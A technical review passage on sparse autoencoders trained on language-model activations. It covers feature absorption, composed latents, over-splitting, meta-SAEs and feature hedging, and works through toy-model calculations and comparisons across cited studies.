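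One numerical example in the paper happens to be a strict hierarchy. The parent fires alone on 40% of inputs and with its child on another 40%, and the child never fires alone. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input. Giving each feature its own latent results in an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the parent's latent towards the child lowers this to about 0.15.

However, the example keeps the child's latent fixed, which rules out absorption. If the child's latent moves to the diagonal and the parent's latent stays where it is, the error falls to zero:

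| Input | Parent latent before selection | Child latent before selection | Latent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 1.00 | 0.71 | Parent |
| Parent and child | 1.00 | 1.41 | Child |

So a TopK SAE can absorb even with tied weights, although tying prevented absorption in the L1 experiments. Under L1, the parent's encoder needs a negative child component to turn the latent off, and tied weights would put that component into the decoder too. TopK doesn't need the negative component, because the child's latent has the larger activation and takes the slot. This doesn't happen under BatchTopK, which compares activations across inputs. The parent's latent has an activation of 1.00 in both rows, so no common cutoff could keep it in one row and remove it in the other.

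### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't require it. They take the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and average the results:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here $h$ is the width of the SAE. If many latents include a bit of the same feature, their directions become more similar and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Squeezing the features into 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped, left the minimum in roughly the same place.

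Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum for Llama but was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 for layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also performed best at an L0 near 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most are too sparse.

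That conclusion is plausible, but 200 is not a measurement of how many features the models use. The two sources of evidence agree less at high L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma, some latents appeared cleaner than at 200, while others appeared more mixed.

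The measure also detects absorption poorly. A fully absorbed pair has a decoder similarity of 0.71, which would raise the average in a 12-latent SAE by about 0.01. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so even thousands of absorbed pairs would barely change the average.

### JumpReLU and direct L0 penalties

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the 50-feature experiment with JumpReLU SAEs. Again, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near the true L0. The SAEs also settled close to that L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, which suggests that JumpReLU makes it easier to find the right setting.

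Their penalty only approximates a count of active latents. For latent $i$ it is $\tanh(c f_i \|d_i\|)$, which rises quickly for weak activations and levels off near 1 for strong ones, so it has a slope where a count is flat. With $c = 4$, the value they use for language models, the penalty on an input with both "animal" and "dog" would be 2.00 for separate latents, 1.96 at $\delta = 0.5$, 1.38 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 1.00 for full absorption. The penalty therefore falls at every step towards absorption, though only slightly at first. These SAEs might settle at the lower L0 that absorbed latents need if they were trained on a strict hierarchy, but none of the paper's toy models includes one.

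Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a hierarchy with an exact L0 penalty. Each active child adds the parent direction $v$ plus its own perpendicular direction $r_i$, scaled by $\alpha$. With $n$ active children, the input is

$$x = n v + \alpha \sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i .$$

They compare one latent per child with a single latent for the parent. The first row below adds the planted directions themselves, calculated in the same way:

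| Latents | Number active | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ and each $r_i$ separately | $n + 1$ | 0 | $\lambda(n + 1)$ |
| One per child, each writing $v + \alpha r_i$ | $n$ | 0 | $\lambda n$ |
| Parent only | 1 | $\alpha^2 n$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 n$ |

The parent-only option has a lower loss than the child latents when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 n/(n-1)$. With two active children and $\alpha = 1$, the switch happens at $\lambda = 2$. Zhang and colleagues call this collapse into the parent "absorption". Chanin and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, in which the child latents have absorbed the parent because each one also writes $v$.

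The planted directions are never optimal, because they always need one more latent than the child latents do and reconstruct the input no better. A weak L0 penalty therefore favours splitting the parent among its children, and a strong one favours merging the children into the parent.

The predicted switching point was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues simulated. But these simulations only compared the two options' losses on random inputs, so they mostly confirm the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs were a better test and matched the prediction to within one step of $k$ in 12 of 16 settings.

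In the four exceptions, which all had 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions. With each child active 30% of the time, about five are active at once, so absorbing the parent would remove only about one active latent in six. The incentive to absorb may have been weaker than in a family with a single child, where absorption halves the number of active latents.

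## Independent features merged into combinations

Absorption depends on a hierarchy, but the reduction in L1 penalty that leads to it, from 2 to 1.41, is possible whenever two planted features are active together. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till argued that SAEs would therefore learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could give each feature its own latent. It could instead use one latent for feature 1 alone, another for feature 2 alone and the third for both together, leaving no latent for feature 3.

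A reader of the post asked how an encoder could do this, since a latent that looks for both features also responds to either one by itself. Another commenter's answer was to combine inhibition with a bias. Written out for features of strength 1, with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, it looks like this:

| Latent | Encoder | Bias | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | $v_1 - v_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
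| Feature 2 only | $v_2 - v_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combination | $v_1 + v_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(With a unit-length decoder, the combination latent's encoder and bias both grow by a factor of 1.41.)

Till described the trade-off in words, but it can also be quantified. Merging features 1 and 2 lowers the loss by about $0.586\lambda$ each time they occur together, while dropping feature 3 raises the loss by nearly 1 each time it occurs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair would have to occur roughly 16 times as often as feature 3 for the swap to lower the overall loss. With the coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ from the main animal-and-dog experiment, the ratio would have to be about 57,000. So when the penalty is weak, replacing a feature with a combination is unlikely to lower an SAE's loss unless that feature is extremely rare.

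A wider SAE can represent the combination without giving up feature 3. Till expected most of the extra width to go to combinations, including several for the same pair of features if their relative strength varies. Bricken and colleagues had acknowledged that their many latents for "the" might be combinations of this kind, and Till thought this was the more likely explanation. In that case, a narrow SAE would learn the common combination of "the" with mathematical prose, and a wider one could add the rarer combinations with topology and abstract algebra.

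### Three colours and three shapes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the argument with coloured shapes. Every input has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle). If all six directions are perpendicular and every feature has strength 1, two SAEs compare as follows:

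| | One latent per colour or shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6 | 9 |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per input | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of inputs on which each latent fires | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The nine-latent SAE has the lower loss at any penalty strength, with either an L1 or an L0 penalty, although none of its latents represents "blue". A decoder bias equal to the average input would reduce both L1 figures, to 1.63 and 1.15, but the ratio between them would remain 1.41.

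Between the two SAEs, "blue" splits into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", which looks just like a general feature splitting into its subtypes. But "square" splits as well, and "blue square" is hard to explain as a finer category within a tree because it has two parents, "blue" and "square".

An SAE needs 20 latents to represent ten colours and ten shapes separately, but 100 to represent every combination. A third property with ten values would raise these numbers to 30 and 1,000. If an SAE has room for only some of the combinations, each one it represents still lowers the penalty a little. In the three-by-three example, adding a "blue square" latent to the original six lowers the average penalty by 0.065, from 2.00 to 1.93.

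### A first test in two dimensions

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), Anders, Neo and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs merge independent features into combinations. They used the smallest possible example, with four features modelled on two colours ($x_1$ and $x_2$) and two shapes ($y_1$ and $y_2$). Each input contains one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally common. They first trained a small network to compress the four features into two dimensions, then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors.

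The network put the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis, so the colour-shape combinations lie along the diagonals. There are four planted features and four combinations, so an SAE with four latents can represent either set.

Anders and colleagues trained five SAEs per setting and varied the learning rate and the L1 coefficient. When the colour and shape in each input had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned colour-shape combinations (the diagonals). In the setting they show in detail, only one of the five SAEs learned any planted features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low L1 coefficient learned planted features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations.

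They found it strange that the effect was stronger when the combinations were less prominent in the data. They also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs then recovered the planted features, but not reliably, and no learning rate or penalty consistently fixed the problem.

The L1 penalty can account for some of these results but not all of them. Suppose an input has a colour of strength $a$ and a shape of strength $b$. Latents along the planted directions reconstruct it at a cost of $a + b$. Latents along the diagonals can also reconstruct it perfectly, at a cost of $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$. The following averages, calculated by hand, assume strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same square arrangement in all three cases:

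| Data | L1 penalty, planted directions | L1 penalty, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| Independent strengths | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Independent strengths, one feature on 75% of inputs | 0.625 | 0.766 |

When the two features vary independently in strength, the diagonal latents reduce the L1 penalty by only 6%. A strong red with a weak circle is encoded as "red circle" plus some "red square", so two latents are active, just as with separate "red" and "circle" latents. An L0 penalty would therefore be the same for both.

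The planted directions give a lower loss whenever single-feature inputs make up more than about 22% of the data, so at 75% they are clearly better. The SAEs that still learned combinations had probably got stuck in a worse solution. In the comments, Till pointed out a related problem: even with equal strengths, where the exact diagonals are optimal, few of the SAEs reached them. Till suspected that such tiny models get stuck easily, and Anders replied that larger SAEs did better in preliminary results. The 75% result therefore reflects problems with training more than the L1 penalty, which the post blames.

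### Were the diagonals the right answer?

Readers also objected to the design of the two-dimensional experiment. One argued that the SAE is never given the experimenter's choice of axes, so learning different ones isn't an error. Another argued that the data's main axes lie at 45 degrees to the planted ones. When strengths are equal, every input lies on a diagonal, and none points along "red" alone. When strengths are independent, the inputs fill a square, which extends furthest along its diagonals. Either way, the SAE may have found the natural directions in the data.

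The objection is convincing when the two features have equal strengths. "Red circle" is then a single direction that scales as a unit, and it's hard to say why the SAE should have learned anything else.

It is much weaker for independent strengths. The second critic described the diagonals as the principal components (the directions of greatest variance), but a filled square has the same variance in every direction. The planted axes differ from the diagonals in that positions along them are independent, whereas a large value on one diagonal rules out a large value on the other. The data therefore do favour colour and shape in one reasonable sense, but the L1 penalty is still 6% lower for the diagonals. The critic gave this lower penalty as the reason SAEs would learn the diagonals, which is essentially Till's original argument.

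Anders agreed with the criticism that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones the post had claimed, and that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features. Anders wished the post had used independent strengths from the start, and said the comment also explained the result with those. After another month of work, Anders no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem, but still argued that learning the wrong directions would matter in a language model, where undoing the mixture might be much harder.

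The same arrangement also happened to be a poor test of a remedy Till had proposed, a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Anders and colleagues tried it with signed and with absolute similarities, and neither version helped. Rotating all four latents by 45 degrees leaves every angle between them unchanged, so the penalty is the same for the planted directions and the diagonals. With absolute similarities, some SAEs ended up with two latents pointing the same way. Separating them would have required moving one latent through a position where its similarities to the others added up to 2.12 instead of 1.

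The failure is little evidence about cases where an SAE has latents for "red", "circle" and "red circle" at once. A "red circle" latent would have a similarity of 0.71 to each of the other two, which the penalty would discourage. A commenter on Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0, but the commenter didn't report whether fewer latents represented combinations.

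### Four independent features and eight latents

*Broken Latents* (2024), a follow-up to the post on toy models of absorption, contains a cleaner test. The test uses four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each with strength 1 and each firing independently on 20% of inputs. The SAE has an L1 penalty, separate encoder and decoder weights, and eight latents, twice as many as it needs.

The objection about natural axes is weak here. Feature 0 fires without feature 1 four times out of five, so the data contain many examples of each feature firing without the other.

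Ideally, four of the eight latents would each match one feature and the other four would never fire. Instead, two never fired, five matched single features, including one duplicate, and one represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were active, this composed latent fired and the separate latents for features 0 and 1 did not, as in Till's example. The pattern resembles absorption, but neither feature is the parent of the other, and each still has its own latent that fires when the feature is active alone.

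The gain from the composed latent is small. Features 0 and 1 fire together on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of inputs, and the latent saves 0.586 each time, or 0.023 on average. The other rows of this table are calculated in the same way and assume perfect reconstruction:

| Latents in use | Width needed | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One per feature | 4 | 0.800 |
| The same, plus one for features 0 and 1 | 5 | 0.777 |
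| The same, plus one for features 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.753 |
| One for every possible combination | 15 | 0.674 |

The composed latent lowers the penalty by about 3% without increasing the reconstruction error, so learning it is better than leaving the latent unused. In the control run by Chanin and colleagues, the SAE had four latents for four features, so it could have added a combination only by giving up a feature. This explains why it recovered the independent features perfectly.

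Three of the trained SAE's latents were dead or redundant, so it had room to merge more features. A latent for features 2 and 3 would have lowered the loss by another 0.023. A different starting point or a longer run might have produced more merging.

Conjecture's much wider SAEs seemed to recover their planted features, but surplus latents don't affect Conjecture's score, so the SAE in *Broken Latents* would also score almost perfectly. A latent for a pair of rarer features also saves less. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of inputs occur together on one input in 10,000, so a latent for the pair would save only 0.00006 per input. In language, though, many features are far from independent, such as words and the topics they appear with, so some pairs will occur much more often than they would by chance.

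An L0 penalty rewards the same composed latent slightly more, because using that latent reduces the number of active latents by one on 4% of inputs. A TopK limit rewards it only when k is too small to give each active feature its own latent.

An SAE with tied weights recovered all four features and left its other four latents unused. Tied weights prevent merging here for the same reason they prevented absorption under L1.

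If features have fixed strengths, the number of useful combinations is limited. Four features have only 15, and a latent for each combination would give the lowest possible penalty. If strengths vary, the number of possible directions is unlimited. A commenter on Till's post raised the same infinite-width limit as Gao and colleagues, in which every input direction has its own latent, but Till doubted that a single encoder layer could reach it. A latent fires when the input's match with its encoder direction exceeds a threshold, so a strong input in a neighbouring direction can also activate it. That would limit how finely an L1 SAE can divide the space, although a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ avoids the problem by keeping only the largest activation.

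### A feature that splits without subtypes

In all these examples, the extra latents at least correspond to something the experimenter planted. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe a split where the extra latents don't. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". One property the model represents is whether the name it should predict came first or second in the sentence.

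Name order has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it. In one attention head, SAEs trained on these sentences split it into many latents, often ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order. The groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. The latents were also more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so Makelov and colleagues concluded that overfitting wasn't the only cause.

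They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 100 dimensions. Each input is either a vector $\mu$ of length 2 or its opposite, $-\mu$, with equal probability, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The data form two clusters, and the ideal SAE has one latent for each. An SAE with only two latents found roughly this solution for L1 coefficients between 1 and 3.

Makelov and colleagues then built an untrained SAE with 1,000 latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from a scaled-down copy of the data, matched each decoder direction to its encoder direction, and gave every latent the same negative bias. For each L1 coefficient, they adjusted only the scale of the encoder. This random SAE had a lower total loss than the best two-latent SAE at every coefficient they compared, up to about 7, where the two-latent SAE almost stops firing. They estimated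 the losses for unlimited data, so a larger training set wouldn't reverse the result. The wide SAEs they trained on the same data also kept many latents active.

The size of the noise explains much of this. Its squared length averages 100, compared with 4 for $\mu$. The two ideal latents lie along the same line, so they can't reduce the average squared error below 99, however well they identify the clusters. Extra latents lower the loss further by reconstructing noise.

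Latents with random encoder directions can still look like pieces of the binary feature. Each direction comes from one cluster and leans slightly towards it. At the largest scale that Makelov and colleagues tried, a rough calculation suggests that a typical latent fires on about 3% of inputs from its own cluster and 0.4% from the other. Inspecting these latents would reveal hundreds that each fire mainly on a small, meaningless subset of one cluster, much like the name-order latents in GPT-2 small.

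Twenty-five parts noise to one part signal is a severe test, so it would help to know how the result changes with less noise. But real activations do contain much more than any one property, and an SAE has to reconstruct all of it. Makelov and colleagues caution that over-splitting is not necessarily a failure, because the binary property may not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations.

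### Taking real latents apart

If wide SAEs learn combinations, their latents should break down into parts. Leask and colleagues looked for evidence of this in SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on GPT-2 small. They matched latents across widths by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, with a cutoff of 0.7. Some latents in a larger SAE matched several in a smaller one, just as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square".

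This method probably misses many combinations. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, barely above the cutoff. A mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as new. But many of the unmatched latents seem to carry new information, because adding them to the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction on average.

Leask and colleagues also developed a more direct method, the *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The original SAE had 49,152 latents, so its decoder directions provided 49,152 training examples. The meta-SAE was a BatchTopK model with 2,304 latents (*meta-latents*), and it used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

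Many of the results were easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

To test the decompositions more systematically, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent, and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The four wrong answers came from random latents, which made the test fairly easy. For example, "Science", "Germany" and "famous people" would be enough to pick Einstein over four unrelated topics, but might not distinguish him from Max Planck.

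The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained directly on GPT-2 small. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the directions in a wide SAE are partly sums of directions from a narrower one.

The decomposition is only partial, since the meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be noise, parts too rare for 2,304 meta-latents to cover, or something specific to Einstein that no combination of general features supplies. GPT-2 small might also have a dedicated Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie close to those of related concepts, and a meta-SAE would break that feature down in much the same way.

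The outcome also depends on how many meta-latents there are. A meta-SAE with six latents, two active at a time, could recover the three colours and three shapes from the nine decoder directions in the colour and shape example. One with nine latents, one active at a time, could return the nine combinations unchanged, making "blue square" look indivisible. Leask and colleagues don't claim that their meta-latents are the model's basic units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

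## Correlated features in a dictionary that is too small

Most of the SAEs discussed so far had at least one latent for every planted feature. An SAE trained on a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, since even very wide SAEs seem to miss some. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues study the smallest case of this shortage, two planted features and one latent. Ideally the latent would learn one feature and ignore the other.

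### One latent for two features

The two features are perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and both fire at strength 1. Feature 1 fires on 25% of inputs. The four experiments differ in how often feature 2 fires with and without it:

| Relation | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is active | Chance of feature 2 when feature 1 is inactive | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | Feature 1 only |
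| Hierarchical | 0.20 | 0 | Feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Anti-correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

The features in the hierarchical case fire at the same rates as "animal" and "dog" in the absorption experiment, but here the dictionary has only one latent. That latent represents "animal" and includes some "dog" in both its encoder and its decoder.

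Even in the independent case, the decoder bias had learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, exactly its firing rate. The bias acts like a latent that is always on. A bias of 0.2 adds an error of 0.04 on the 80% of inputs without feature 2, but it cuts the error from 1 to 0.64 on the other 20%, so the average error falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

As a control, Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases with two latents. Both SAEs recovered the planted features perfectly, so correlation alone does not cause the mixing.

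A stronger L1 penalty helps only in the positively correlated case, where the latent was mixed at a coefficient of 0.001 and clean at 0.1. An encoder that includes some of feature 2 also fires weakly when feature 2 appears alone, which happens on 7.5% of inputs. If the penalty is strong enough, this extra firing raises the loss more than mixing lowers it. This also requires the correlation to be weak enough, and here it is only about 0.13.

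In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never appears alone, so the mixed latent fires no more often than a clean one. In the anti-correlated case, the component of feature 2 is negative and doesn't make the latent fire more often either. Raising the penalty did not fix the mixing in either case.

### Why squared error favours a mixture

Squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so tilting the "animal" latent slightly towards "dog" removes more error than it adds. The same is true when there are too few TopK slots.

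The best tilt is easy to find for a tied latent without biases or an L1 penalty. Let $l$ be its direction, with length one. On input $x$ the latent fires at $l \cdot x$ and writes $(l \cdot x)\,l$, so the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - (l \cdot x)\,l\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - l^\top M l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top].$$

Only the last term depends on $l$. The error is therefore lowest when $l$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, the second-moment matrix of the activations. (The ReLU changes nothing here, because a direction between "animal" and "dog" never gives a negative activation.) If $p_{10}$ is again the probability of an animal alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both features, then

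$$M = \begin{pmatrix} p_{10} + p_{11} & p_{11} \\ p_{11} & p_{11} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2 p_{11}}{p_{10}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the best latent and "animal". The angle is zero only if dogs never occur. These values, calculated by hand, are for the two settings that Chanin and colleagues plot:

| Animal alone | Animal with dog | "Dog" to "animal" in the best latent | Error of a clean "animal" latent | Error of the best latent |
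|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.300 | 0.046 |

In the first setting, the tilt adds an error of about 0.08 to each animal alone and lowers the error on each dog from 1 to about 0.45.

Chanin and colleagues plot the expected loss as the latent moves from pure "animal" to pure "dog". Both curves have a single minimum between pure "animal" and an equal mixture, as calculated. On their scale, where 0 is "animal" and 0.5 is the equal mixture, the minima should be at 0.23 and 0.46. Their earlier write-up gives an exact quadratic equation for the weight of "animal", and its solutions, 0.77 and 0.54, correspond to the same two mixtures.

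They also find that an L1 coefficient of 0.1 leaves the minima in place. Calculated by hand, the change in each ratio is less than 0.005, towards slightly more mixing.

Using the plain length of the error as the loss confirms that squaring causes the mixing. In the earlier write-up's example, "animal" appears alone on 35% of inputs and with "dog" on 20%. The length is lowest for a clean "animal" latent, while the squared error is lowest for a mixture. Switching from squared error to length partway through training gave a clean latent in the hierarchical, positively correlated and anti-correlated cases. This wouldn't always work, since both losses are lowest for a mixture when most animals are dogs.

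### Correlation or co-occurrence

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, disagree that correlation drives hedging. They argue that hedging depends on how often features occur together, whether or not that is more often than chance. They calculate the exact losses for three features and two latents, and give one example of hedging without correlation and one of strong correlation without hedging.

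The matrix $M$ seems to support them, because $p_{11}$ is a raw probability of co-occurrence. For the independent features in the single-latent experiment, $M$ predicts a mixture with 0.62 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1, but the trained SAE didn't mix the two features at all.

The decoder bias explains the difference. Mencattini and colleagues set all biases to zero, as does the derivation above. With a free decoder bias, the best single latent points along the top eigenvector of the *covariance* matrix, which subtracts the co-occurrence expected by chance. Independent features then don't mix, and the best bias is 0.2 along feature 2, as in the trained SAE. In the hierarchical case, the covariance matrix gives a ratio of 0.25, which also matches the experiment. For ordinary SAEs, which have a decoder bias, correlation therefore predicts mixing better than raw co-occurrence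 does.

Mencattini and colleagues also assume that a latent writes each feature either fully or not at all. This rules out the slight tilts that Chanin and colleagues found, and probably explains how strong correlation can leave the features separate in the Mencattini model.

Features can also merge without any correlation if their directions overlap. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, prove this for tied SAEs with too few latents, assuming independent, very rare features, no biases and one active latent per input. The best SAE sorts the features into groups and gives each group one latent, whose direction is the top eigenvector of the group's summed second-moment matrices. If two features in a group are perpendicular and one is more important, the latent points along that one, but if they overlap, it points between them.

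Lee and colleagues studied models that represent images and text in a shared space, where a concept's direction can differ slightly between the two. In their synthetic version, an SAE trained on both kinds of input merged such pairs of directions when they were close. Superposition could therefore cause a narrow SAE to mix even features that fire independently.

### Twenty features and five latents

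With more than one latent, training also determines which features an SAE represents. *Broken Latents* describes a test with 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with five latents. The firing rates rise steadily to 30% from the first feature to the last, while the strengths fall from 20 to 1. Leaving out a feature adds its firing rate times its squared strength to the average squared reconstruction error. This product is highest for features 4 to 8 (counting from 0). When all features fired independently, both a tied and an untied SAE learned exactly those five.

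The researchers then made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent. In a tied SAE, the latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12 and a negative component of the other child. When both children are active, the two latents would otherwise add too much of feature 12 to the reconstruction, and the negative components reduce the excess.

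Tied weights had prevented absorption when there were enough latents, but they didn't prevent this mixing. A penalty that pushes latents apart wouldn't have helped either, because the five latents were already perpendicular to one another.

The mixing was visible in a histogram of activations. Each of the three clean latents had one peak, while the two mixed ones had four. For the latent that mainly represents feature 7, the peaks correspond to these combinations:

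| Active features | Activation |
|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | Strong |
| 5, 7 and 12 | Strong, but reduced by feature 5 |
| 12 alone | Weak |
| 5 and 12 | Weak, and reduced by feature 5 |

Several peaks would be a useful warning sign in a real SAE, because finding them doesn't require knowing the true features. However, the researchers struggled to use this sign on language models, where they suspect the peaks overlap. Features that vary in strength would also blur the peaks.

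In another run, the parent was feature 6, whose omission would increase the loss the most. The SAE used only two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, with the spare latent representing feature 3. So even a feature important enough to have its own latent can lose it when its children are also important.

This kind of damage can also occur without a strict hierarchy. The earlier write-up on hedging describes another SAE with five latents trained on 20 features, this time with random correlations. Five features, uncorrelated with one another, fired on about 25% of inputs, and the other 15 on about 10%. The SAE mainly learned the five common features, but every latent picked up components of the others. Raising the rarer features' firing rate to 15% made the mixing much worse.

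### Hedging and absorption compared

Chanin and colleagues contrast the two problems as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity objective | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents | Each feature has one | One feature has none |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| "Animal" latent's encoder | Includes negative "dog" | Includes positive "dog" |
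| "Animal" latent's decoder | Clean | Includes positive "dog" |
| Wider SAE | Worse | Better |

Hedging and absorption also harm different uses of a latent. In a strict hierarchy, a hedged "animal" latent still fires on every animal and nothing else, so it detects animals perfectly. But adding its decoder direction to a model's activations to steer the model toward animals would also add some of the "dog" direction. An absorbed "animal" latent has the right decoder direction but does not fire on dogs.

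The encoder alone isn't always enough to distinguish hedging from absorption. Anti-correlated features put a negative component in a hedged latent's encoder, just as absorption does, so the decoder is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, which is closer to absorption. They rule out hedging in SAEs on the language model Pythia-160m because the encoders and decoders they examined had a median similarity of 0.94. Under the original definition, hedging changes both in the same way, so high similarity isn't evidence against it.

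The contrast in width is also less strict than the table suggests. Mencattini and colleagues show that an SAE with two latents for three features can do best with one latent for "animal" without "dog" and another for both together, leaving out the third feature. They call this feature splitting, but the two latents are the absorbed pair. A narrow SAE can therefore absorb some features while hedging others. Too small a $k$ causes similar mixing even when the SAE has enough latents, and *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* also calls this "hedging".

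### What a broad latent stands for

A natural reading is that a narrow SAE's "animal" latent is the parent and the more specific latents in a wider SAE are its children. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formalizes this reading. In this version, the children divide the parent's inputs among themselves but all keep its decoder direction.

Hedging undermines this picture, because the broad latent may not have had the parent's direction to begin with. Suppose a narrow SAE has one latent for "animal" and "dog", and a wider one has the absorbed pair. The following cosine similarities are calculated by hand from the mixtures above:

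| Data for the narrow SAE | Similarity to the wide "animal" latent | Similarity to the wide "dog" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Animal alone 0.3, with dog 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Animal alone 0.1, with dog 0.3 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Matching latents by direction would suggest a clean split in both cases, since all four similarities exceed the 0.7 cutoff that Leask and colleagues used. But in the second row, the narrow latent points in almost the same direction as the wider SAE's "dog" latent. It still fires on every animal, so a researcher looking at its activations would probably call it "animal".

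The mixture also depends on the training data. If the researcher added more text about dogs, the "animal" latent would turn further towards "dog" even though the language model hadn't changed.

The problem is worse when a parent has several children. *Broken Latents* also includes a single-latent test in which the parent fires on 30% of inputs and each of two children fires on 40% of those. Tied and untied SAEs both learned a mixture of all three features and left out a fourth, independent one. Each child's weight, calculated from the covariance matrix, should be about half the parent's, which would give the latent a similarity of only 0.80 to the parent. This mixing is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs too, because their inner prefixes are narrow SAEs.

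### Measuring hedging in language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues look for a side effect of hedging. When a feature gets its own latent, the older latents that included part of it should lose that part. They call their measure the *hedging degree*, and compute it in these steps:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens of text.
2. Make a copy with 64 extra latents, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
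3. For each original latent, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended version from its direction in the extended one.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.
5. Average the result over all the original latents.

Training both versions for the same length of time prevents ordinary drift from being counted as hedging. The comparison uses the decoder because absorption should change only the parent's encoder.

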